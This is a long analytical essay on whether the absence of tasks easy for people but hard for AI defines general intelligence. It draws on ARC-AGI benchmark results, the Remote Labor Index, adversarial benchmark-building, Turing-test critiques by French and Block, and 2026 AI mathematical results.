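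People recover from their failures in a way that the Go programs did not. Someone who has learned about the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees the lines as unequal, but knows to measure them, and will do the same with new drawings of the same type. KataGo still lost to new versions of the ring after extensive training on old ones. A fairer search for gaps in today's AI systems would therefore have a second stage, in which the searcher explains the mistake once, allows the system the ordinary tools that a person would have, and tries a new variant. Failures that remain after this stage would be much stronger evidence of a difference between people and machines than failures on a first attempt.

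### Have the goalposts moved?

The organisers of the ARC series denied that a high score on any single version would mean AGI, and they repeated this when they launched ARC-AGI-3, half a year before GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it. People often complain that whenever AI passes a test, the organisers announce a harder one and declare that AGI is still some way off. That complaint would be fair if they had promised in 2019 that a high score would mean AGI and then withdrawn the promise in 2024.

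The gap claim has also kept the same criterion since December 2024, which is that nobody can make another task that is easy for people and hard for AI. A new test shows that AI has not met that criterion, rather than changing it, because the tasks were easy for people before anyone wrote them down. The organisers also haven't belittled the old tests once AI passed them. ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to measure whether a system can explore, build a model of an unfamiliar world, set itself goals and plan. In September, ARC Prize wrote that Astra "clears this bar" and called the result meaningful progress.

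Part of the complaint is still valid. ARC Prize says the result is not AGI because the games are narrow and have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. That is true, but it was equally true in March, when scores were below 1%, and it would be true of almost any test that a foundation could afford to run. A critic can reasonably ask which result would have changed the organisers' minds. Under the gap claim, a failed search for new gaps should change them, but the organisers have not specified how long or thorough that search would have to be, so they can always respond to a success with another test.

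The standard for general AI would change if later tests stopped using tasks that ordinary people find easy. This may soon matter, since Faisal reports that the fourth version, planned for early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas.

### What each new gap costs

In the inductive argument, every new gap counts the same, whether it is a trick question someone thought up in minutes or a game that took a team a year to design. If each gap takes more effort to find than the last, "people always find another" could remain true for decades while mattering less and less.

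*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a small-scale search for such gaps, using a website where people tried to write examples that a language model would get wrong and other people would get right. The model answered at once, so writers could see whether an attempt had worked and try again. Other people then checked the apparent successes. The share of all attempts that fooled the model and passed this check gives a running measure of how hard gaps are to find. Dynabench also records failed attempts, which published benchmarks normally leave out.

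The method grew out of *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which asked people to write statements that a model would wrongly judge to follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither. About 18% of attempts produced a confirmed error in the first round, and about 8% did against a stronger model in the second. The rate stayed near 9% in the third round, although the model had improved again, because the writers also got passages from new sources. Errors can become easier to find when the search moves to new kinds of material, as the visual tests of 2026 also suggest. Researchers should therefore track the rate separately for text, pictures, games and other material.

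Money is a less sensitive measure than the success rate. Suppose that each attempt costs $5 of a designer's time, that the AI system fails a share p of the attempts, and that each failure goes to a panel of ten people at $130. If the panel confirms that half of these tasks are easy for people, the expected cost of one confirmed gap is

(5 + 130p) ÷ 0.5p = 10/p + 260 dollars.

A confirmed gap costs about $293 at p = 30% and $1,260 at p = 1%, so finding one costs only about four times as much when the system is 30 times harder to fool. Human panels make up most of the cost at first, which hides the improvement. At p = 0.01%, a confirmed gap costs about $100,000, nearly all of it spent on failed attempts.

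ARC Prize's disclosures about its own tests give a rough idea of the costs. In the December 2024 post, it put the cost of having a person solve a task from the first test at roughly $5. For the third test, trying out the candidate games on 486 people at $115 a session would have cost at least $56,000, not counting bonuses or design work.

Time may be the greater constraint. According to the same post, ARC-AGI-2 had been in development since 2022, and work on the third test had begun by December 2024. The second test took more than two years to build and lasted about one year. The third took at least 15 months and lasted less than half as long after its full launch. If this continues, there will be long periods, like the current one, when the old test is finished and the next one isn't ready.

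Finding a single gap costs less than these figures suggest, because a benchmark needs many tasks of matched difficulty, which must be kept secret and tested carefully on people. In about two months, Kelly and colleagues assembled 321 new questions that met their conditions. AI tools that invent tasks for a few cents could make the search cheaper, though people would have to confirm that the tasks are easy.

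A current Google contest could supply better data. Until 15 December, the public can submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, for $50,000 in prizes, which Rojas says are merchandise instead of cash. If the organisers also published how many questions people tried, how long they spent and how many of the failures other people found easy, the contest would give a baseline for late 2026. Repeating it every six months with the same rules and prizes would show whether new gaps are getting harder to find.

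## Does a remaining gap show that general intelligence is absent?

Imagine an AI system that does every job, including keeping accounts, designing bridges, nursing patients through a robot body, and proving theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. But it can't solve one kind of coloured-grid puzzle, which requires reflecting a shape across a slanted line. Most ten-year-olds can solve these puzzles, but the system fails every one, however often someone explains the rule.

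The gap claim implies that this system is not AGI, because it fails a kind of task that people find easy. That conclusion seems to have little practical use. It would not help a nurse predict whether the hospital would still need nurses, and someone who knew only that the system was "not AGI" would guess wrongly about nearly everything it can do.

People have such gaps too. About one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green and would fail a grid puzzle that depended on the difference. Nobody concludes that these men lack general intelligence, because color blindness doesn't affect the rest of their thinking.

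A defender of the gap claim can object that the example makes the failure harmless by stipulating that the system does every job well. Some jobs require reflecting shapes. Tailors cut a left sleeve from the pattern for a right one, and dentists work in a mirror. A system that couldn't reflect a shape should make mistakes in those jobs. If it does them all well, it must have some way of reflecting shapes, and its trouble with the puzzle must come from something smaller, such as how it reads the grid. Researchers who test a real system can't assume that it does every job well. They have only a failed puzzle and a limited list of successes from which to judge whether the same fault will affect other tasks.

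### Gaps that nobody pays for

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Reflecting shapes in coloured grids is not economically valuable work, so the imaginary system is AGI under this definition even though it fails at that task. The argument for such a definition is roughly that people care about AGI because of how it would affect work, science and power, so the definition should ignore tasks that have no bearing on these.

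The choice of definition has practical consequences. In the same Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A project about to finish the imaginary system would trigger that promise under the economic definition. Under the gap claim it might not, because of the mirror puzzles. (OpenAI's principles of April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).)

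Chollet's 2019 formula partly addresses the objection by weighting each task by its value, so failing a worthless task barely lowers a system's score. The gap claim omits these weights, so failing any task that is easy for humans, however trivial, is enough to disqualify a system as AGI.

The economic definition is ambiguous, because "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. A system could meet any of these versions and still be useless at looking after small children, for example. The definition also depends on what an economy pays for. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and modern farm machinery does nearly all of that work better than they did, but it would not be AGI even if it were driverless.

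ARC Prize's main objection is that the definition measures skill, which developers can "buy" with enough training data. A company could collect examples of one occupation after another until its system did most paid work, and the system might still be unable to learn a newly created job.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reply in *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, by comparing AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living. The calculator could not do the new jobs those people retrained for. They argue that an AI that automated all current remote work, and had not merely learned the test's examples, would probably have many of the general skills that people have, and so could do the new jobs too. This is plausible if the work is varied enough. Training a system in one skill at a time gets more expensive as the list of skills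 grows, while a system that learns new jobs by itself avoids most of that cost.

The complaint about skill gained through task-specific training also applies to ARC Prize's own puzzles. The organisers write in *ARC-AGI-3* that they believe leading models needed less adaptation during the first two tests because they had trained on so many similar puzzles, by accident or design. Their evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to the digit 3 as green and the digit 6 as magenta. That is the correct colour code for ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A developer can have a model write and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. Developers can therefore train for skill at grid puzzles too, though that skill is much less useful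 than skill at editing video.

### Did ARC-AGI-1 announce the reasoning models?

A puzzle without economic value could still be useful as an early warning. From 2019 to 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more data, and scores on the first test, ARC-AGI-1, hardly moved. They rose when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that ARC-AGI-1 was at that time "the only benchmark to precisely identify the advent of frontier AI fluid reasoning". The organisers connect this change to the coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, that found a large market over the following year.

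Part of the claim holds up well, because simple puzzles require few other abilities and so can reveal an improvement that is still too small to let an AI finish a whole project. Chollet called the o3 result a breakthrough on the day it appeared, so its importance was not seen only in hindsight. An index of paid work would have shown little sign of the improvement. Even in October 2025, ten months after the o3 result, the best agent that Mazeika and colleagues tested completed only 2.5% of their freelance projects. When every system scores close to zero, a test can't register improvements too small to complete a project.

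Calling ARC "the only benchmark" to show the change is too strong, however. When OpenAI announced o3, it also reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That was far above earlier models' scores, so people could have noticed the change without ARC. OpenAI had trained the version of o3 that took the ARC test on 75% of the public training puzzles, so some of the rise in its ARC score may reflect practice.

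The score was informative because o3 could also write programs and do mathematics. In the 2024 contest, before o3 appeared, a purpose-built system reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by training further on each puzzle during the test. That was also a large rise, but it did not signal the arrival of a new kind of general assistant.

This history gives the gap claim some support. For five years, failure at a children's puzzle was a sign that language models lacked something that mattered well beyond puzzles. But it is one case, and the organisers can't yet point to a similar record for the later tests. It also shows only that a gap can be a useful sign of a missing ability, which doesn't justify defining general intelligence as the absence of gaps.

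### Paid projects and unfamiliar games

The Remote Labor Index is an attempt to measure the economic standard directly. Mazeika and colleagues asked experienced freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork, to sell them samples of past work. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

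The AI system receives the brief and the files and submits its own version. Three evaluators compare that version with the professional's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority of the evaluators says yes.

The best rate in October 2025 was 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Many of the failures were crude. About 18% of the AI deliverables had problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the model of that name at 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

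These figures can be compared with ARC Prize's results for the same models:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | not listed | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | not listed | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | not listed | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.9%, with the adapter | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 41.3% |

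Ranking the six models by ARC-AGI-2 gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the index, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 (1 would be identical order). This is only weak evidence of a link between the two standards, because newer models tend to be better at everything and five of the six come from one company.

The top models rank differently depending on whether AGI is measured by the puzzle tests or by the index of freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra has the best scores in the table on both puzzle tests, but it failed about four in five freelance projects and completed only half as many as Fable 5.2.

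Some of the difference may come from the tools. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that Photoshop and some other professional programs did not run on the Linux desktop that agents used for the index, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes. The Center for AI Safety later gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work, but the desktop still ran Linux.

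The kind of work matters even more. The index excludes physical labour, teamwork and jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring. Evaluators must also be able to see or hear the result, so the projects tend to involve images, video and sound. In February 2026 the best scores on three tests of economically valuable work were 4% on the index, 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, and 74% on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Brand and Burnham also warn that the tasks are more self-contained than most real jobs, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

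OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra at launch, according to EconoTimes (October 2026), although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the launch as the start of an "AGI era". A score of 41.3% on the index would not meet the Charter's definition even if the 240 projects represented the whole economy, because it covers less than half of the projects and the automation rate includes work that only equals the professional's.

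Another reason not to treat the index as a test of general intelligence is that no individual could do well on it. One person would have to model jewellery in three dimensions, arrange music, draw floor plans and animate advertisements, all to a professional standard. An ordinary adult without training would probably complete fewer projects than Fable 5.2. The index compares one machine with hundreds of specialists, which is reasonable for forecasting the effect on jobs. But if failing most of it showed that the machine lacks general intelligence, it would show the same about nearly everyone.

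ARC Prize is therefore right that the economic standard differs from intelligence. But that doesn't make the gap claim true, because some remaining gaps may have as little to do with general intelligence as an inability to animate advertisements does.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still gives unreliable answers to a few families of everyday questions in Humanity's First Exam, where most model errors come from misreading a picture. Those questions matter more than the mathematics under the gap claim, but they would matter under the Charter only if the same weakness spoiled paid work.

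### The test that only seagulls pass

The philosophical form of this dispute predates language models. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both hidden, and tries to tell which is which. In the version now called the Turing test, the machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing.

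French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepts that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but objects to concluding that a machine that fails is not. French imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they watch a seagull and a candidate machine on radar screens, and certify that the machine flies if they can never tell it from the bird. Stones and soap bubbles fail, as they should, but so do helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds, because the test only detects whether something flies like the island's seagulls.

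French thinks the Turing test similarly picks out human intelligence, because an interrogator can ask questions whose answers depend on having lived a human life. For example, an interrogator could ask the candidates to rate "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear and for a glamorous film star. Most English speakers find it sweet for the bear and terrible for the star. They can't look the word up, so they react to half-conscious echoes of "cuddly", "ugly" and the Ugly Duckling. The interrogator could collect ratings from a sample of people the day before, put the same questions to both candidates, and identify the one whose answers were further from the average as the machine. French calls such questions subcognitive because they probe associations below the level of deliberate thought.

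French argues that banning these questions would not help, because ordinary questions depend on the same associations. A person asked to rate dry leaves as hiding places may remember jumping into a pile of them in autumn. These associations also depend on the body. A being like us in every way except that its eyes were on its knees would have different associations with trousers, bicycles and crowded corridors. Enough questions would distinguish it from a human, even though the position of one's eyes is not essential to intelligence.

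French was too confident about what machines without bodies could do. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) had a simple program answer the Flugly questions using a search engine. For the teddy bear, it counted the pages on which a word beginning with "Flu" appeared near "bear" and divided that count by the number of pages about teddy bears. On a scale from 1 to 10, the program gave Flugly 10 for the bear, 2 for an accountant in a comic film and 1 for the actress, the same order French had given. The actress's rating was based on a single page. French's side replied, in *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions*, that the method failed on other simple examples and that a clever interrogator would still expose the machine.

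Modern language models have absorbed far more of these associations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. Longer questioning may still favour the interrogator. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. The studies also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit.

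The seagull argument still holds despite these results, and even Turney agreed that the Turing test demands too much. The argument also has some force against the gap claim. ARC Prize uses people as the standard because the human mind is the only proven example of general intelligence, just as the islanders use seagulls because they know of no other flyers. But the islanders are more careful, because they accept that a machine that fails their test may well be able to fly, whereas under the gap claim, a single failure proves that AGI is absent.

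The gap claim is in one respect more lenient than the Turing test, because a machine doesn't have to imitate people and isn't penalised for being faster or better than they are. In a comparable test of flight, a machine would only have to do whatever seagulls do easily in the air. An aeroplane would fail because it can't land on a harbour post, though its speed would no longer count against it. The islanders would then have to deny that an aeroplane carrying 300 people across the Atlantic was flying.

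### What core knowledge leaves out

ARC Prize avoids this problem by restricting its puzzles to core knowledge, which rules out questions such as the one about rating teddy bears. French's later essay, *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, contains another question that this rule would exclude. If people put their palms together, fold their middle fingers down so that the knuckles touch, and try to part each of the other pairs of fingers in turn, the ring fingers will hardly move. Anyone with two working hands can find this out in seconds, but a system without hands can only learn it by reading about it.

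French would have doubted that such a filter could work. A test of general intelligence has to include categories and analogies, and French argued that questions about these would always expose a machine without human experience. ARC's grid puzzles are almost pure analogies, since the solver has to work out how the example grids were changed and change a new grid in the same way. Machines now solve more than 90% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, so they can evidently acquire the abilities needed without growing up as people. This counts against French's claim that no filter is possible, though not decisively, because the best solvers have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

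The restriction removes most of what is specific to one culture, but the puzzles still depend on traits specific to people, because core knowledge is a theory about what *human* infants start with. Puzzle designers also rely on human taste when several rules fit the examples, as with the three grey shapes in the invented grid puzzle. An intelligent machine with other habits might choose a rule that few people would and be marked wrong, for much the same reason that it might misjudge Flugly. Allowing a second attempt reduces this problem, but checking each puzzle on people doesn't, because the checkers share the designers' habits.

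Someone who answers French this way also defends a narrower claim, that an AGI would have no gap among tasks that need only core knowledge. The narrower claim is more plausible than the original, but under it a failure to understand a joke or fold a towel would no longer count against a system, even though those failures are among the easiest to recognise.

### When a simple failure reveals a larger one

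The best argument for taking small gaps seriously is that a failure on a simple task has few possible causes. If a system botches a legal contract, it may not have known the relevant law, or it may have lost track of a clause or misunderstood the client. If it fails a puzzle that needs almost no knowledge, it may lack an ability that it needs for everything else too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark's games similarly, as the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also require.

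A failure is weaker evidence that a system lacks an ability when systems with that ability often fail too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system lacks some widely used ability. Systems without it fail a certain puzzle 95% of the time, and systems with it fail 10% of the time for minor reasons, such as an awkward format. One failure raises the chance that the system lacks the ability from 20% to about 70%. If systems with the ability instead fail 40% of the time for minor reasons, the chance rises only to about 37%.

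Successes on other tasks are evidence too. Suppose the system from the 70% case goes on to succeed at ten jobs that normally need the ability, and that a system without it would manage each job half the time. If the jobs are independent, the chance that the ability is missing drops to about 0.2%. The inference is therefore especially weak for the imaginary system at the start of the section, because its successes at every job outweigh any evidence from the mirror puzzles.

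Before taking a gap as evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, a tester should check that the system can read the task and remember what it has done. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 looked like an inability to explore, but its score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That may be a reasonable requirement for AGI, but failing with that harness is weak evidence that a model can't explore.

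The tester should also check whether the AI fails at other tasks that need the same ability but are otherwise different. A failure that appears only in one format is more like colour blindness than a lack of general intelligence. The early language models' failures were broader. They failed many kinds of ARC puzzles, larger models failed them too, and the models that finally did better also improved at mathematics and programming.

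Visual perception is the best current candidate for such a gap, because models make similar mistakes with simple pictures and in paid work. Mazeika and colleagues describe floor plans that don't match the client's sketch and a house whose appearance changes from one view to the next. They attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when it involves images or sound. In the July update, the tasks that agents still couldn't do included transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. Models did about as well on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones.

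Better vision only partly accounts for better scores on the index. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's score on a chart-reading test rose from 44.8% to 73.4%, and its score on the index rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. That fits the idea that better vision leads to better work. But GPT-6 Astra scores 71.0% on the chart-reading test, nearly as high as Fable 5.2, and completes half as many projects. The index also favours visual work, so it makes any weakness in vision look more important than it would be in, say, accountancy.

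Evaluators could test the link by sorting the projects by how much visual checking each one needs. If models that misread simple pictures failed mainly the projects where someone has to look closely at the result, the weakness found by the simple questions would matter for work. If those models failed just as many projects that consist of text and code, the cause would have to be something else.

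## Would an empty gap be enough for general intelligence?

The other half of the gap claim is that a system is AGI if no task is easy for people but hard for it. Someone could agree that every remaining gap counts against a system and still reject this half for two reasons. First, the system might do every easy task only because its developers had prepared it for all of them. Second, it might match ordinary people at everything they find easy but lack abilities that only some people have.

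### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined the extreme case of preparation, a machine built to hold a typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a judge types an opening line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that line and prints the next one. When the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. For an hour it talks as sensibly as its programmers would, but only by looking up replies. Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

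If the programmers extended the list to pictures, games and the movements of a robot arm, the machine would have no gap. It would even seem to learn. Given an explanation of a new card game, it would find an entry that starts with that explanation and continues with competent play. This machine is AGI on the existence reading of the gap claim, but it has almost no intelligence by Chollet's 2019 formula, because the formula divides by prior knowledge and the list is entirely prior knowledge.

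Nobody could build such a machine. The screen in an ARC-AGI-3 game has 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, which allows about 10^4,932 pictures, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Block knew the list would be impossibly long, and replied that a definition of intelligence should also be correct for machines we can only imagine.

That reply works against the gap claim as a definition of general intelligence, but only weakly against treating an empty gap as evidence of it. A system that fits in a data centre and copes with a broad sample of unfamiliar games can't have stored them one by one, so it must have rules that each cover many cases. Its success doesn't show whether it found those rules while playing or learned them in training.

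### Millions of similar puzzles

ARC Prize believes that real models have closed part of the gap through this kind of training. Its *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a loop in which a model writes puzzles, solves them and trains on its correct solutions. The method works if the private test puzzles are too similar to the public ones. A developer who generates millions of puzzles in the public style will then have a close match for nearly every private puzzle, so the model has little left to work out during the test. Keeping the test puzzles secret does not prevent this, because the model never needs to see them.

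The paper's evidence is the run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being told it. Randomly matching digits to ARC's ten colours would get both of the quoted digits right about once in 90 tries, so the model had almost certainly been exposed to ARC data. But the code has been public since 2019, and knowing it wouldn't help a person find the hidden rules, so the run doesn't show how much of the model's score came from practice.

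Comparing scores across formats is more informative. On ARC Prize's list of results, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Both results date from autumn 2026, when a model could still close most of the gap on one kind of puzzle and barely narrow it on the next. But the games also require memory and planning over many moves, so the drop doesn't prove that practice explains the puzzle scores. A cleaner experiment would keep the puzzles equally hard for people and change only their appearance, such as by using hexagonal cells or beads on a string. If the models' scores fell much more than people's did, practice would be the likely explanation.

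People, like AI systems, reason better about what they know, so the organisers' wider claim that human reasoning, unlike AI's, doesn't depend on knowledge of the field is too strong. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. When Griggs and Cox ran it in 1982, almost nobody chose correctly with letters and numbers, but about three-quarters did when the rule concerned the legal drinking age. People do seem to need far fewer examples than AI to learn a subject.

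### Can unfamiliar tasks reconcile the two definitions?

ARC Prize's learning-efficiency definition of AGI accounts for how much preparation a system needed, but its gap claim doesn't. ARC Prize also says on its definitions page that AGI must adapt to problems its developers "did not anticipate", which may connect the two definitions.

Suppose every task allowed only a fixed number of examples or moves, and no developer had prepared a system for similar tasks. A slow learner would run out of examples or moves and fail, so its inefficiency would show up as a gap. The two definitions would then nearly always agree, at least about machines that someone could build.

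The difficulty is making sure that tasks are unfamiliar. For the games, the designers used a test based on program length. If one program could play two games and was at least 50% shorter than their two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, if each game had a 400-line solution, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer would meet that threshold. This is a sensible way to keep the games distinct from one another, but it can't show whether they resemble an AI company's private training data.

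Making test tasks unfamiliar also makes scores harder to compare. ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets are alike, which makes scores on them comparable but also makes training on similar puzzles effective. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper now recommends private tasks that differ in kind from anything public. With such tasks, a developer's score on the public set is a weaker guide to how its system will do on the private one.

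Records of how a system plays can be good evidence that it learned during the game. Frieder's contest system had no training on the test games and had to work out their rules as it played. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves. In a maze game with guards, and with a setup that let it run code, Astra wrote a program for finding routes, then added one to handle combat and another to handle moving patrols. It also checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Block's machine would not need to do any of this. However, training may have taught the models how to explore games in general. In each contest, one of Frieder's selected entries used a version of the model trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the success or failure of its attempts.

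"Efficiency" also needs a unit. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists data, time, computing and risk as resources that a learner might save, and uses the number of moves as a proxy for all of them. It considers the test beaten when a system matches human efficiency in moves on games it has not seen before. Astra did so with the adapter, so by the organisers' own measure it learned these games at least as efficiently as people. By price, it was still far less efficient than a human tester. Nobody has a fair way to compare what Astra knew from training with what people knew from growing up before either made a first move.

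To keep denying that Astra is AGI, the organisers therefore need to show that it fails at something outside the games, or at least say which other tasks a system would have to learn.

### Did o3 only try combinations?

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argued that even a very high score on ARC-AGI-1 was no sign of intelligence. They define a skill as the ability to reach a particular goal under known conditions, and intelligence as the ability to create new skills for unknown ones. When all the conditions are known in advance, skills can replace intelligence completely. Their argument about OpenAI's o3 goes as follows:

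1. A small, fixed set of operations, such as mirroring a shape or changing its colour, is enough to express the rule of every ARC puzzle.
2. The solver can check any proposed rule on the example grids before answering.
3. A system with enough computing power can therefore solve the puzzles by trying combinations of operations until one fits.
4. This is how o3 reached 87.5%, at an estimated cost of $346,000.
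5. Most real problems come without a ready-made set of operations and don't allow the solver to test answers beforehand, so the method can't lead to AGI.

The method in the first three steps works up to a point. With 100 operations there are 100 million ways to apply four in a row, and a computer can test many of them. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver that searches for programs without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost less than a hundredth of a cent. But today's best models score above 90%, and nobody has come close to that by plain search.

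The fourth step is the weakest. OpenAI has not published how o3 works, so Pfister and Jud had to infer it, and the figures ARC Prize released in December 2024 are evidence against their inference. In its cheaper configuration, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, each about 55,000 tokens (word fragments) long. That is enough to consider dozens of rules in words, but not millions. The expensive configuration made 1,024 attempts per puzzle and scored only about 12 points higher. The model must have selected a few promising rules to try, and making good guesses is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

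The organisers take almost the opposite view of trial and error. In its analysis of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) declared of systems that propose an answer, check it and revise it that "refinement is intelligence". This goes too far in the other direction, since a program that revised its answers at random would also refine them eventually. The efficiency definition has an advantage over both slogans because the number of attempts matters.

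The fifth step was a fair criticism of the grid puzzles, because the solver can already see from the format what kind of answer to look for. Pfister and Jud compare this with travel planning, where deciding to treat a journey as a problem of money and time is one task and finding the cheapest route is another. ARC puzzles test only something like the second. The criticism applies less to the games, which have no stated goal. Each trial is also a move that lowers the score, so a system that tried everything would do badly. But some games have an undo button, and the games respond the same way every time, unlike a patient or a customer.

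### Is inventing something easy?

Even a system that learned every easy task on the spot might never have a valuable new idea. ARC Prize seems to regard this as the next difference to measure. According to Faisal, the organisers said in the results they released on 4 December 2026 that ARC-AGI-4 would launch in the first quarter of 2027. They aim it at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. In September, ARC Prize had already written that it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

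Whether ordinary people find it easy to have new ideas depends on what "new" means. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Most people have ideas of the first kind every day. A group of children with a ball and three chairs will invent a game within minutes, and someone without a doorstop will use a shoe. Very few people ever have an important idea of the second kind.

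Small inventions can also be hard when a particular one is required. In a well-known puzzle, the solver has to join nine dots arranged in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pen. Hardly anyone manages it unaided in a few minutes, because the lines have to extend outside the square. So people often fail when only one answer will do, even though they invent easily when many are acceptable. This makes invention hard to assess in a test that needs a definite way of marking answers.

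ARC Prize could stay within the gap claim by keeping its old procedure. It could set short tasks that require a small new idea, try them on ten untrained people and keep those that at least two can do. An invented example is a game that players can't solve by counting objects in the usual ways, so they have to think of a new quantity to track. If AI failed such tasks, they would be part of the gap.

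If the new test instead demands ideas that would impress a scientist, a system could do everything that people find easy and the organisers would still deny that it was AGI because it couldn't invent. They would in effect be giving up half of the claim, that an empty gap is enough, but they would still have their other definition, on which AGI can acquire any skill a human can. The wording "genuinely new ideas" suggests this more demanding version, but the foundation has always checked its tasks on members of the public and may well choose the more modest one.

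### Theorems, training methods and relativity

AI's mathematical results in 2026 make it harder to argue that AI lacks inventiveness. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI. Later in the year, OpenAI produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

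None of this counts under the gap claim, because none of it is easy for people. But ARC Prize's definitions page still says that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery, which is no longer true of discovery.

According to Faisal, the organisers' explanation is that leading AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. They think the ARC-AGI-3 games draw on the same abilities. This explanation usefully distinguishes answering a question from thinking of one. Riemann had stated his hypothesis in 1859, and others can check a proof of it. But "exhaustively" understates the achievement, because there are far too many possible proofs to try them all, and mathematicians had worked on the same formal statements for generations without success.

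It is also hard to tell from announced successes how often AI fails. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies report their successes but leave out the failures, the cost and the amount of human help. To address this, they chose 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem, with no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. That success rate is low, but the standard is very high, since the mathematicians who had tried these problems had all failed to solve them and an ordinary person would presumably score zero.

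Models did worse on a test closer to invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested whether they could devise a method for training AI as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. This supports the organisers' belief in an invention gap, though the gap here is between models and specialists.

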